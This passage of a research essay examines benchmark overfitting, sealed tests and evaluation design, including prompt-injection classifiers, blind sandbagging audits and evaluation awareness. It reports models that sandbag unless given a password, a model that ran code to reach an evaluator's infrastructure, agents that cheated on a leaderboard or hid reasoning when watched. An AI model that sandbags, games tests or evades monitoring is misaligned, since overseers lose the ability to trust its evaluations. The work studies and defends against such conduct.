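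The table gives the error rates, where lower is better. The last two columns show how many points each method gained over standard augmentation.

| Method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C̄ | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
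| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Standard augmentation did slightly better on the new corruptions, but every other augmentation method did worse. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, kept only an eighth of its gain. AugMix, which blends copies of an image altered in several ways, kept 60%. The two methods were practically tied on ImageNet-C but 4.2 points apart on ImageNet-C̄, so a developer using only the old benchmark would have had no reason to prefer AugMix. The gains for ANT and both versions of DeepAugment are less exact because the researchers used networks that others had trained with different settings.

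The pattern was similar on the CIFAR-10 version. Patch Gaussian's gain fell from 10.0 points to 3.3, AugMix's from 15.9 to 11.1, and AutoAugment's from 7.6 to 6.1.

Testing on fresh photographs would not have revealed any of this, because a classifier that has learned to cope with noise should also cope with noise on new photographs. Patch Gaussian would have kept nearly all of its 8.8 points. The lost gains are consistent with shift overfitting, but we cannot tell from error rates alone whether a method's developers aimed at ImageNet-C or happened to choose an augmentation that resembled it. In either case, the high score is a misleading guide to how the classifier will handle unfamiliar damage.

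ImageNet-C̄ probably exaggerates the loss on a typical new corruption, because its designers chose corruptions that were unlike those in ImageNet-C. The results also depend heavily on which corruptions it contains. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, hardly better than the 57.4% for standard augmentation, while AugMix would still have led with 54.3%. Resemblance between the augmentations and the corruptions does not fully explain the losses. Stylized-ImageNet repaints photographs in the styles of other pictures, and its images look unlike any of the corruptions, but it lost two-thirds of its gain.

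### Leaving out whole datasets

Researchers can also create new shifts from existing data. *When Benchmarks Lie*, by Max Fomin, does this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Such prompts include requests for harmful material, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and instructions hidden in the emails or documents that an AI agent processes. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations as it processed the prompts.

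The usual evaluation is five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts together, trains on four-fifths of them and tests on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth has been tested. On Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an AUC of 0.996, where the AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen malicious prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. When Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time and tested on it, the AUC was 0.912. Across four language models, the difference between the two AUCs ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

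Cross-validation tests a classifier on fresh samples from the datasets it was trained on, so the classifier can score well by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. This works here because most of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. A second classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. But Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the whole gap. Removing 14 features identified as shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because others took their place. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the data, changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

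For six datasets, Fomin also compared a classifier trained on other prompts from the same dataset with one that had never seen that dataset. Both were tested on the same kind of prompts, though not on identical samples, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the results. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another, so a good result on one omitted dataset does not reliably predict the result on the next. The choice of language model mattered just as much. On a dataset of attacks against agents that use software tools, the classifier caught 98.9% of attacks when it used Llama's activations and none when it used Qwen-3.5-2B's.

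When comparing the four language models, Fomin chose which layer to read by its accuracy on the omitted datasets. This is a mild form of the test-domain selection that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn against, so even the lower scores may be slightly too high. Testing on omitted datasets is a good way to expose a classifier that relies on the quirks of its training sources. An evaluator would need a dataset from outside the collection to catch a developer who has tuned for all of it.

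### Allowing for difficulty

A drop in accuracy therefore has at least three possible causes: sample overfitting, shift overfitting and a harder test. Human performance is an imperfect check on difficulty. Recht and colleagues found that the new CIFAR-10 images were no harder for humans on average, although every model did worse on them. Likewise, the equal human solve rates on GSM8k and GSM1k don't rule out that GSM1k is harder for models. Comparing models gives better evidence. Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k than on GSM8k, so greater difficulty is a poor explanation for why other models with similar GSM8k scores did worse on GSM1k.

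The general remedy is to run an ordinary method, not adapted to the old test, on both tests and see whether the adapted method keeps its lead. Mintun and colleagues did this with standard augmentation. They also tested five networks that owe their robustness mainly to other things, such as larger training sets or different architectures. Their errors changed by −3.4 to +1.1 points from the old test to ImageNet-C̄, with no consistent rise, so the new corruptions were not harder in general.

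Leads can also change with difficulty alone. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each classifier has a skill s and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A classifier's accuracy is then

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose that one classifier scores 90% and another 95%. If a harder test reduces the quantity in the outer brackets by 1 for both, they score about 61% and 74%. The lead has grown from 5 points to 13, though neither classifier's skill has changed. An adapted method could lose much of its real advantage in such a test and still appear to have kept its lead.

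Evaluators can avoid this in two ways. They can adjust the new test until the ordinary method scores about the same on it as on the old one, as Mintun and colleagues did. If that is impossible, they can run many ordinary methods on both tests, plot the new scores against the old, and see whether the adapted method falls below the line the others form. In the simple model, applying the inverse of Φ to the accuracies puts the points exactly on a line. A change in ranking is also informative if the scores differ by more than chance would explain, because extra difficulty that affects all methods alike cannot reverse their order.

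Even a well-matched new shift adds only one observation. Mintun and colleagues argue that developers should treat each kind of corruption as a data point. ImageNet-C has 15 kinds, and many augmentation methods combine only about ten basic alterations, so this dataset is tiny. Standard practice would be to hold out some kinds for the final test. The extra corruptions that come with ImageNet-C for validation are too similar to the main ones to serve as that held-out set. ImageNet-C̄ did serve as one for methods that already existed in 2021, but its code is now public, so developers can tune new methods to its ten corruptions.

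## Keeping the shift secret

An organiser can keep a new test such as ImageNet-C̄ informative for longer by keeping secret how its shift was constructed until scoring is over. Many tests described as "private" or "hidden" withhold much less.

### What an organiser can withhold

An organiser can withhold the type of failure the test is designed to detect, as well as the test items, their distribution and the construction rule. The table shows what each level of secrecy would mean for CoinRun.

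| Withheld | What developers still know | What the secrecy prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The coin moves, and how often it appears in each part of the level | Memorizing the test levels or tuning to them |
| Items and distribution | The coin moves | Practising on levels with the same spread of coin positions |
| Items, distribution and rule | Something that matched the goal in training will stop matching it | Building a method for displaced coins |
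| All of these and the type of failure | The agent will face unfamiliar levels | Preparing only for goal misgeneralization |

Only the last two levels protect against shift overfitting.

Withholding the type of failure makes a test more realistic but much harder to pass. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), one team secretly trained a model to misbehave, and another team had to tell it apart from a nearly indistinguishable harmless one. With hints about the misbehaviour, methods based on adversarial attacks picked the right image classifier every time. For language models, every effective method needed some hint. A method that needs hints may still be useful against a known problem, but nobody can supply a hint about a problem they haven't foreseen.

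### From commitment to publication

A sealed benchmark can run in five steps:

1. Commit to the shift. Before accepting entries, the organiser puts the test items, the program that made them and the scoring rules into a file, and publishes the file's cryptographic hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can recompute from the file, and changing a single character of the file produces a different one. The organiser also adds a long random number to the file, because otherwise developers could hash their own guesses and look for a match.
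2. Accept frozen entries. Developers submit a trained model or their training code, and cannot change it afterwards. The organiser can test a trained model only on departures from the data it has already learned from. With training code, the organiser can also invent a new training condition with a different proxy, such as a game in which the key always lies under a lamp. This tests the method itself, but the organiser has to pay for the training.
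3. Run the entries in isolation. They run on the organiser's machines without network access, so that no test items get out.
4. Return limited feedback, ideally one result per entrant after entries close.
5. Publish the file and retire the shift. Anyone can then check the hash, look for errors and recompute the scores. Developers can still use the shift for practice, but a good score on it no longer counts as a sealed result.

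Isolation matters more when the entry is an AI agent that can act on its own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a hacking test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt did no damage, but a similar attempt that succeeded could expose a sealed test.

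Organisers have to restrict feedback more than they would on an ordinary leaderboard. Query-limited scoring such as the Ladder protects thousands of test items, but a developer needs far less information to identify a shift. If a developer suspects that the organiser has chosen one of 16 possible shifts, four pass-or-fail results can be enough to identify it, provided the developer designs each entry to pass under half of the remaining candidates.

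### The private sets of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks begun by François Chollet. In the first two versions, each task illustrates a different rule with a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes two levels of secrecy for the tests in ARC-AGI-2. The organisers use 120 "semi-private" tasks to score commercial models, which means sending the tasks to the companies' servers and risking a leak. They keep another 120 tasks fully private for the final scoring of a competition on Kaggle.

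In 2025, 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries to that competition, and the best scored 24.03% on the private tasks at $0.20 per task. Systems with larger budgets did much better on the semi-private set. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) reports 72.9% on that set at $38.99 per task, and 76.11% on the public evaluation tasks. Land attributes the gap partly to technical restrictions and outages during the official run. The gap of about 3 points could also be due to chance, since the semi-private set has only 120 tasks.

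Larger gaps have been common. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, finds that scores drop by 10–20% from public to private tasks. Only 13 of the 66 papers it covers report both scores.

A small gap is evidence against sample overfitting, but it cannot rule out shift overfitting if the secret tasks resemble the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, acknowledges that this applies to the foundation's earlier benchmarks. A developer can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them and check the answers, then train on millions of the solutions. The foundation believes something like this has happened with leading models, intentionally or not.

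ARC-AGI files represent colours by numbers. In a passage of its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched green to 3 and magenta to 6, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the benchmark or the colour code. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material, much of which is public. It does not show that private tasks leaked, or how much the training raised the score.

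The foundation concludes that designers who want to test generalization must make private data differ in distribution from any public demonstration. In effect, they must withhold the construction rule as well as the items. ARC-AGI-3 therefore consists of small games with no instructions, in which the player must work out the goal. To check that two games differ, the designers ask whether a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably too similar. In March 2026, humans could solve all the games and leading AI systems scored below 1%.

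A model may score low on a new version of a benchmark because the tasks are harder, even if it did not overfit to the old version. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0% on the predecessor's semi-private tasks and 3.0% on the new ones. The new tasks were harder by design, taking people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. Less than a year later, Land's system had passed 70% on ARC-AGI-2.

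### Competitions with a different shift at the end

Some organisers give developers one shift to practise on and use another for the final scores. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) did this for weather forecasts, translation and vehicle movements. Its weather models train on tropical, dry and mild climates. The practice shift is to snowy climates in July and August, and the final test uses snowy and polar climates from mid-May to early July, which is seasonally further from the training data. A group of ten models had a root-mean-square temperature error of 1.52 °C on familiar conditions, 2.12 °C under the practice shift and 2.37 °C under the final one. Practice results would therefore have made the models look somewhat more robust than they were.

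Their paper says that developers should not assume they know whether or how the data will shift, but it also gives the climates and dates of the final test. The shift is therefore no longer secret to anyone who builds a method after reading the paper.

*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) withheld more. It added a task in which a model must mark the damaged areas in brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. The training scans come from four cities. Developers can practise on 25 scans from Ljubljana, but the final test uses 74 from Lausanne that nobody can download. Instead, developers submit packaged software to Grand-Challenge, an outside platform that hosts the leaderboard.

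The Lausanne scans are hidden for privacy and legal reasons, so the organisers cannot publish them when scoring ends. But their paper gives the scanner model, the image resolution and the number of experts who marked the scans. The Ljubljana and Lausanne scans came from the same scanner model, so a developer who tunes on the practice shift also prepares for part of the final shift.

*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on detecting deepfakes (faces altered by AI) that came closer to the full protocol. The organisers provided 1,000 training images with common kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and compression. The public test added less common damage and a new method of faking. Teams received it without labels 24 hours before the deadline and could submit only once. The organisers then ran the top teams' code and trained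 models on a private test that no team had seen, which added two more unusual kinds of damage and another faking method.

The table gives each detector's AUC on the two tests.

| Team | Public test | Private test | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowReal | 0.922 | 0.917 | −0.5 |
| INTSIG | 0.890 | 0.882 | −0.8 |
| AntInternational | 0.923 | 0.869 | −5.4 |
| HCMUS-Aqua | 0.878 | 0.852 | −2.5 |
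| acvlab | 0.846 | 0.801 | −4.5 |
| Reagvis Lab | 0.843 | 0.793 | −5.0 |
| Hit Virlab | 0.842 | 0.762 | −8.0 |

Each test had 1,000 images, so chance could explain changes of up to about 3 or 4 points. The ranking hardly changed, and Hopf and colleagues saw no reason to suspect that anyone had trained on the public test images.

The exception is AntInternational, which led the public test and came third on the private one. The organisers had avoided basing the tests on noise types from an earlier paper of their own, because they expected participants to know it. AntInternational started from that paper's list of image damage and added other types. These included salt-and-pepper noise and conversion to greyscale, which both appeared in the public test, so the team had in effect guessed part of the shift. ShallowReal was practically level with AntInternational on the public test and finished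 4.8 points ahead on the private one, so the private test's greater difficulty alone is a poor explanation. Shift overfitting would produce this result, but a single team's score cannot establish the cause, and the new faking method may also have contributed.

### Blind audits

Organisers can also test people and their tools by withholding facts about a model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran such an exercise with staff from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A model sandbags when it conceals its abilities during a test. A red team prepared five language models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers verify that the models still had the ability. The other three were benign but had odd habits that might look suspicious.

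A blue team had to find the sandbaggers without knowing how the models were trained. A referee enforced the information barriers and judged the answers. The teams first played a trial game with simpler models, partly to check the barriers for gaps. To win, the blue team had to give each sandbagger a probability of at least 90% and each benign model no more than 50%, and support every accusation with understandable evidence.

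In the first phase, with 160 person-hours, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three benign models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, and it got two right, the same score it would have got by flagging every model. The organisers withheld the first result until both phases were over, so the second phase was also blind. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one team and so few models cannot give a reliable detection rate.

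After the game, both teams tried further techniques knowing the answers, and some looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that these results are not strong evidence that the blue team could have won with those techniques. The researchers have since released the models, so later teams can study them but cannot easily repeat the blind test.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave up secrecy to make a test that others can repeat. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. An AI agent investigates each model without knowing its behaviour and submits ten guesses, succeeding if any is right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generates many varied text openings for the model to continue.

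The investigating agent does not know which behaviour a model has been given, but anyone who builds a tool for the agent can now read the list of 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their own tools on 12 models covering six of the behaviours, and the overall averages include those six. Results also depended on how they had planted a behaviour. The best tool reached 86.6% on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but helped much less with models trained on example conversations. If AuditBench had included only models trained on documents, the tool would have looked far more dependable than it is.

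### How secrecy fails, and what the remedies cost

Even a small chance of a leak weakens the evidence considerably. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a pass under an unknown shift raised the probability that a method was general from 10% to 50%. If there is a one-in-five chance that the developers learned the shift, narrow methods pass 24% of the time on average instead of 10%, and a pass raises the probability only to 29%.

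Some organisers reveal information through scores to guide developers. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) compares public and hidden rankings in a competition for industrial AI agents. The rank correlation was 0.62 for planning tasks and −0.13 for carrying plans out. The organisers recommend using the hidden tests from the start, so that teams work towards the right target. This makes sense if the aim is to produce good agents for those tasks. But with a sealed shift, teams would gradually learn from the same feedback what had changed. Noisy hidden scores could also produce a correlation near zero, so it doesn't show which ranking to trust.

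A hash commitment takes little effort and stops organisers from changing the shift unnoticed after they have seen the entries. It does not show that the shift was fair, or that nobody told a favoured team about it. Organisers could also commit to several shifts and reveal only the one that gives the result they prefer, so they need to list every commitment publicly, with a deadline for opening it. If they correct a mistake after committing, the new version will not match the hash, and they then have to publish both versions and explain the difference.

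Outsiders cannot inspect a secret test for wrong labels or impossible tasks, and the unsolvable hacking test shows that expert evaluators make such mistakes. Organisers can catch some of these mistakes themselves. The ARC-AGI-2 organisers kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. For ARC-AGI-3, the organisers ran programs that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, to find crashes and levels that a player could finish by luck. Neither check replaces critical review by someone with no stake in the benchmark.

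An independent custodian can provide that reader. The custodian holds the test, checks a sample of items, runs the entries and confirms that the organiser followed the rules. This is especially valuable when the organiser also sells or develops one of the methods, as Aligned AI did with HappyFaces. But a custodian costs money, needs enough expertise to recognize a flawed item, and is one more party that could leak the shift. A custodian also can't stop developers from guessing the shift. An organiser can make guessing harder by asking people with no published work on the subject to design the shift, though they may produce a worse test.

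Delayed publication lets outsiders check everything eventually. *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to estimate properties of the universe from simulated maps of matter. The training maps came from 101 simulated universes with different values of those properties. The team that did best on new maps of the same universes was not among the top six on maps of ten unfamiliar ones. The organisers have since made a larger test from 82 unfamiliar universes, which they will release only after the competition's next phase to keep it from leaking into that phase. Until then, outsiders cannot check the new test's quality.

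Organisers can avoid some of these problems by using material that does not exist when the competition begins. *SF20K Competition 2025* (2026) tested how well models understand short films, and its private test used films released during the competition. The team that led the public leaderboard in the main track did not finish in the top three. This protects the items without anyone having to keep them secret for long. It doesn't necessarily change the construction rule, because new films can resemble old ones, and the organiser cannot choose what shift the new material will bring.

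### When the model recognizes the test

A model may be able to detect that it is being tested even if its developers know nothing about the sealed shift. One way is through training data, which can include papers about benchmarks and leaked test items from which the model learns how the shift works. Gemini 3 having learned the ARC-AGI colour code is a small example. For the same reason, organisers should not reuse a retired shift on the assumption that a new team has never heard of it.

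Models can also notice cues in the test itself, such as an artificial story or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. Unlike a CoinRun agent, which has no concept of a test, current language models often consider that they might be in one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos Preview privately considering this in about 29% of transcripts.

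The UK's AISI published newer results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In 96% of runs of one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

The rise from 29% to 96% doesn't measure a trend, because the two figures come from different tests, and an obviously artificial test will raise suspicion in almost any capable model. A model may also consider that it is being tested without behaving differently. But the institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. The accompanying technical report,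 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

Evaluation awareness affects validity because the difference between a test and ordinary use is a distribution shift. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a model's behaviour as a policy π(a | x, r), where a is the action, x the task and r the setting, either evaluation or deployment. The evaluator sees tasks and actions only in the evaluation setting, so a model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only in tests can produce identical results, however many tests the evaluator runs.

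Santos-Grueiro also proves that the possible difference in behaviour is limited by how much information about the setting reaches the parts of the model that determine its actions. The idea is easiest to see in a simplified version. Suppose that tests and real use are equally common, and let q be the highest accuracy with which anyone could tell them apart from that internal information. Then

|P(harmful action in use) − P(harmful action in tests)| ≤ 2q − 1

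If the best possible accuracy is 50%, no better than chance, the two probabilities must be equal. At 60% they can differ by up to 20 percentage points, and at 95% by up to 90. These are upper limits, so a model that recognizes every test may still behave the same way in tests and in use.

An evaluator cannot easily show that q is low. If one classifier fails to find the information, a better one might succeed, and the model may use cues the evaluator has not thought of. The evaluator can still make tests more like real use and report how often the model considers that it may be in a test. If it does so in 96% of runs, the remaining 4% are too few and too unusual to show how it behaves when it does not consider this.

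The Institute for Security and Technology argues that testing before release remains necessary but that developers should rely more on gradual release and monitoring after release. This provides evidence of how a system behaves in actual use, though some failures will be discovered only after they have affected users.

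## Automated researchers optimising against safety benchmarks

Most evidence so far about tuning against a known test comes from methods that many teams developed for their own reasons. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a more direct experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents spend days tuning methods against named benchmarks, then tried the methods on tests the agents had not seen.

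Unlike CoinRun and VQA-CP, the study's benchmarks have no fixed training condition with a built-in proxy, because the agents chose their own training data. But the study also examines whether results on tests that a developer knows carry over to tests that the developer doesn't know.

### How the agents worked

Chen and colleagues studied ten alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves contrary to what its developers or users want. The failures include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing). For each failure, they chose a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) that showed it clearly.

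Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of published methods and the results so far, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how it scored. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. The scores went onto a leaderboard that all five agents could read. Most runs produced 150 to 220 methods.

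The agents' instructions listed the three to five benchmarks that counted towards the score, with the untrained model's result on each and a hint about how to improve it. A monitor read each method's code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also checked 1,601 runs for cheating and excluded the 2.4% in which they found it.

### The score and the capability check

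For each benchmark b, the scoring program computed how much of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which means multiplying the n fractions together and taking the nth root. Suppose that a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third. The ordinary average would be 60%, but the geometric mean is

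(0.90 × 0.90 × 0.01)^(1/3) ≈ 0.20

A method that leaves even one of the three benchmarks unimproved scores zero overall. The winning method for sycophancy closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another but scored only 26.4% overall, which implies that it closed less than 10% on the third. A method that closed 40% of the gap on all three would score 40% and rank higher.

A model can look safer because it has become less capable, so Chen and colleagues also tested college-level knowledge, school arithmetic and the ability to follow detailed instructions. They rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. With only 200 to 300 questions per test, a score had to drop by more than about 11 to 13 points for a method to be rejected. The winning methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases,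 by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass the check, but a drop in all ten cases is unlikely to be due to chance. In the first version of the paper, published in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues described the methods as preserving general capability. They later changed this to "largely preserving".

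### The hidden benchmarks

For each failure, Chen and colleagues withheld one more benchmark from the agents, storing its data under a separate user account that only the scoring program could read. The agents knew a hidden benchmark existed but not which one. They also never saw the test questions of the named benchmarks, because they submitted trained models and received only overall scores.

A hidden benchmark had to test the same mechanism as the named benchmarks but have a different distribution, through new scenarios, a new subject area or a new task format. The mechanism had to match because one failure can have several causes. For example, a model that lies under pressure may need a different remedy from one that lies because someone told it to.

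The table gives the winning scores that Chen and colleagues reported on the named benchmarks and describes each hidden test. They repeated the training on a second, larger model, and the last column shows how many times larger it was than the first.

| Failure | Gap closed, named benchmarks | Hidden test | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text adventures where reward conflicts with ethics | 2× |
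| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Attacks on a model that uses software tools | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unfamiliar kind of jailbreak | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, in new occupations | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Cases under a different privacy law | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 41% | Other games from the same collection | 4.7× |
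| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2× |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False assumptions and repeated pushback | 2× |

The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. This result would be very unlikely if the methods had no effect beyond the named benchmarks, so at least some of the improvement carried over. But beating an untrained model is a weak test, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement carried over.

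The criterion of a shared mechanism also limits how new the hidden tests could be. It suits testing whether a remedy works beyond the examples it was tuned on. But the developer of a deployed system may not know which mechanism will cause the next failure, and these tests provide no evidence about that case. The hidden tests for power seeking and privacy violation were particularly close to the named benchmarks, because their questions came from another part of a benchmark that the agents were already trying to improve on.

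The hidden benchmarks were also not sealed in the sense of the previous section, because they were public or built from public material. The literature survey covered well-known datasets and benchmarks for each failure, so an agent could have read about a hidden benchmark without knowing that it would be used in the evaluation. The agents also relied heavily on published techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. Using such techniques could bring in knowledge of these failures and of how researchers test for them, even if an agent never thought about the hidden benchmark.

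Chen and colleagues reran the selected training method from scratch on the larger models, and the gain on the hidden benchmark persisted in all ten cases. In four cases, the larger model also came from a different family, such as Microsoft's Phi instead of Meta's Llama. This is good evidence that the methods do not depend on quirks of one small model, but weaker evidence about frontier systems, because the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

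### Taking the best of many scores

The percentages in the table are probably too high, because each is the best of many noisy measurements. Suppose that 150 methods all have a true accuracy of 70% on a benchmark where the untrained model scores 50%, so each has closed 40% of the gap. If the benchmark has 200 questions, about the average in this study, chance will typically move a measured score by 3.2 points in either direction. The highest of 150 independent scores will exceed the true accuracy by about 2.6 times that amount, reaching roughly 78.5%. The top method on the leaderboard will appear to have closed 57% of the gap, although it is no better than the others.

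The real bias is probably smaller because the methods differed in quality, they all faced the same questions, and the overall score combined several benchmarks. However, the agents received exact scores after every attempt, without the limits a procedure like the Ladder would impose, so they could also adapt their next method to chance features of the test questions.

Chen and colleagues point out this bias in their comparison with human researchers. They asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose training methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the humans had to submit their ideas without seeing a score, while each agent could revise its work after every result, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of many attempts than for the quality of the agents' ideas.

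This bias does not affect the finding that the top-ranked methods beat the untrained models on all ten hidden benchmarks, because Chen and colleagues had ranked those methods only by their scores on the named benchmarks. For the remaining tests, they chose the leading method with the highest hidden-benchmark score. Because they had used the hidden benchmark to select the method, they needed a new final test.

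### Petri

The final test was Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model audits another. Petri starts from a short written instruction called a seed, rather than a fixed list of questions. In this study, the seed described the failure and included an instruction for the auditing model to invent a new scenario that might trigger it. The auditor then held a conversation of one, three or five turns with the model under test. A judge model rated the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 1 is safest. For jailbreaks, a clear refusal scored 1 and detailed help with a harmful request scored 8 or more.

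On Petri, the selected methods made the models safer than their untrained versions for almost every combination of failure type and conversation length. With these methods, the larger models always scored at least as well as their untrained versions. Nobody had used Petri to choose the methods, so these results are stronger evidence of transfer than those on the hidden benchmarks.

The improvement varied greatly. In three-turn conversations, the average score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to a perfect 1. The average for deception fell from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28% of the way. Yet the two methods had done about equally well on the named benchmarks, with 79% and 82%. The scales are not strictly comparable, because Petri counts only the worst moment in a conversation, but a developer who saw only the benchmark scores could not have predicted the difference.

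Chen and colleagues also audited weaker methods for these two failures, choosing the methods by leaderboard rank. Each figure comes from 100 audits.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. The middle-ranked method for deception did as well as the winner in the audit, and the method near the bottom made the model slightly worse, despite a positive score on the named benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may provide no more useful information beyond a certain point, that small models may have reached their limit, or that further progress may be too slow to detect with so few methods. Taking the best of many noisy scores could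 also produce this pattern, because luck accounts for more of the differences near the top.

Two extra runs show that a benchmark score can be a poor guide to the audit result. The agents in these runs could train a method only if a judge model considered it sufficiently surprising. For sycophancy, the best such method scored 34% on the named benchmarks, compared with 23% for the best method from the ordinary run. In the audit, however, it did worse than the ordinary method and was barely safer than the untrained model. For power seeking, the best methods from both runs scored 41%, but the more surprising one was much safer in the audit. One run of each kind is too little evidence to judge whether novelty helps.

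Petri has weaknesses as a final test. Its seeds describe the same mechanisms as the benchmarks, so it tests new scenarios but not new kinds of failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and the agents were also Claude models. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that shared weights, data and training may make errors in AI-generated research more correlated than those in human research. If that applies here, an auditor from the same family could overlook what the agents overlooked. Audit conversations can also look artificial, and Anthropic has developed a measure of how easy Petri's transcripts are to distinguish from real use.

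### Hill-climbing on a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues suspected that the methods transferred because the agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once. To check, they repeated the prompt-injection run with only one benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of the two Tensor Trust tests that the agents in the main run had also tried to improve on, it made the model worse on one (closing −11.9% of the gap) and left it practically unchanged on the other (2.0%).

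However, the same method closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the main study's hidden benchmark for prompt injection, according to a chart in the first version of the paper. If Chen and colleagues had tested the method only on InjecAgent, they would have concluded that it generalized well. A method can therefore do well on one hidden benchmark and fail on two others aimed at the same problem, which weakens the main prompt-injection result. The large improvement in Petri is better support for the method behind that result.

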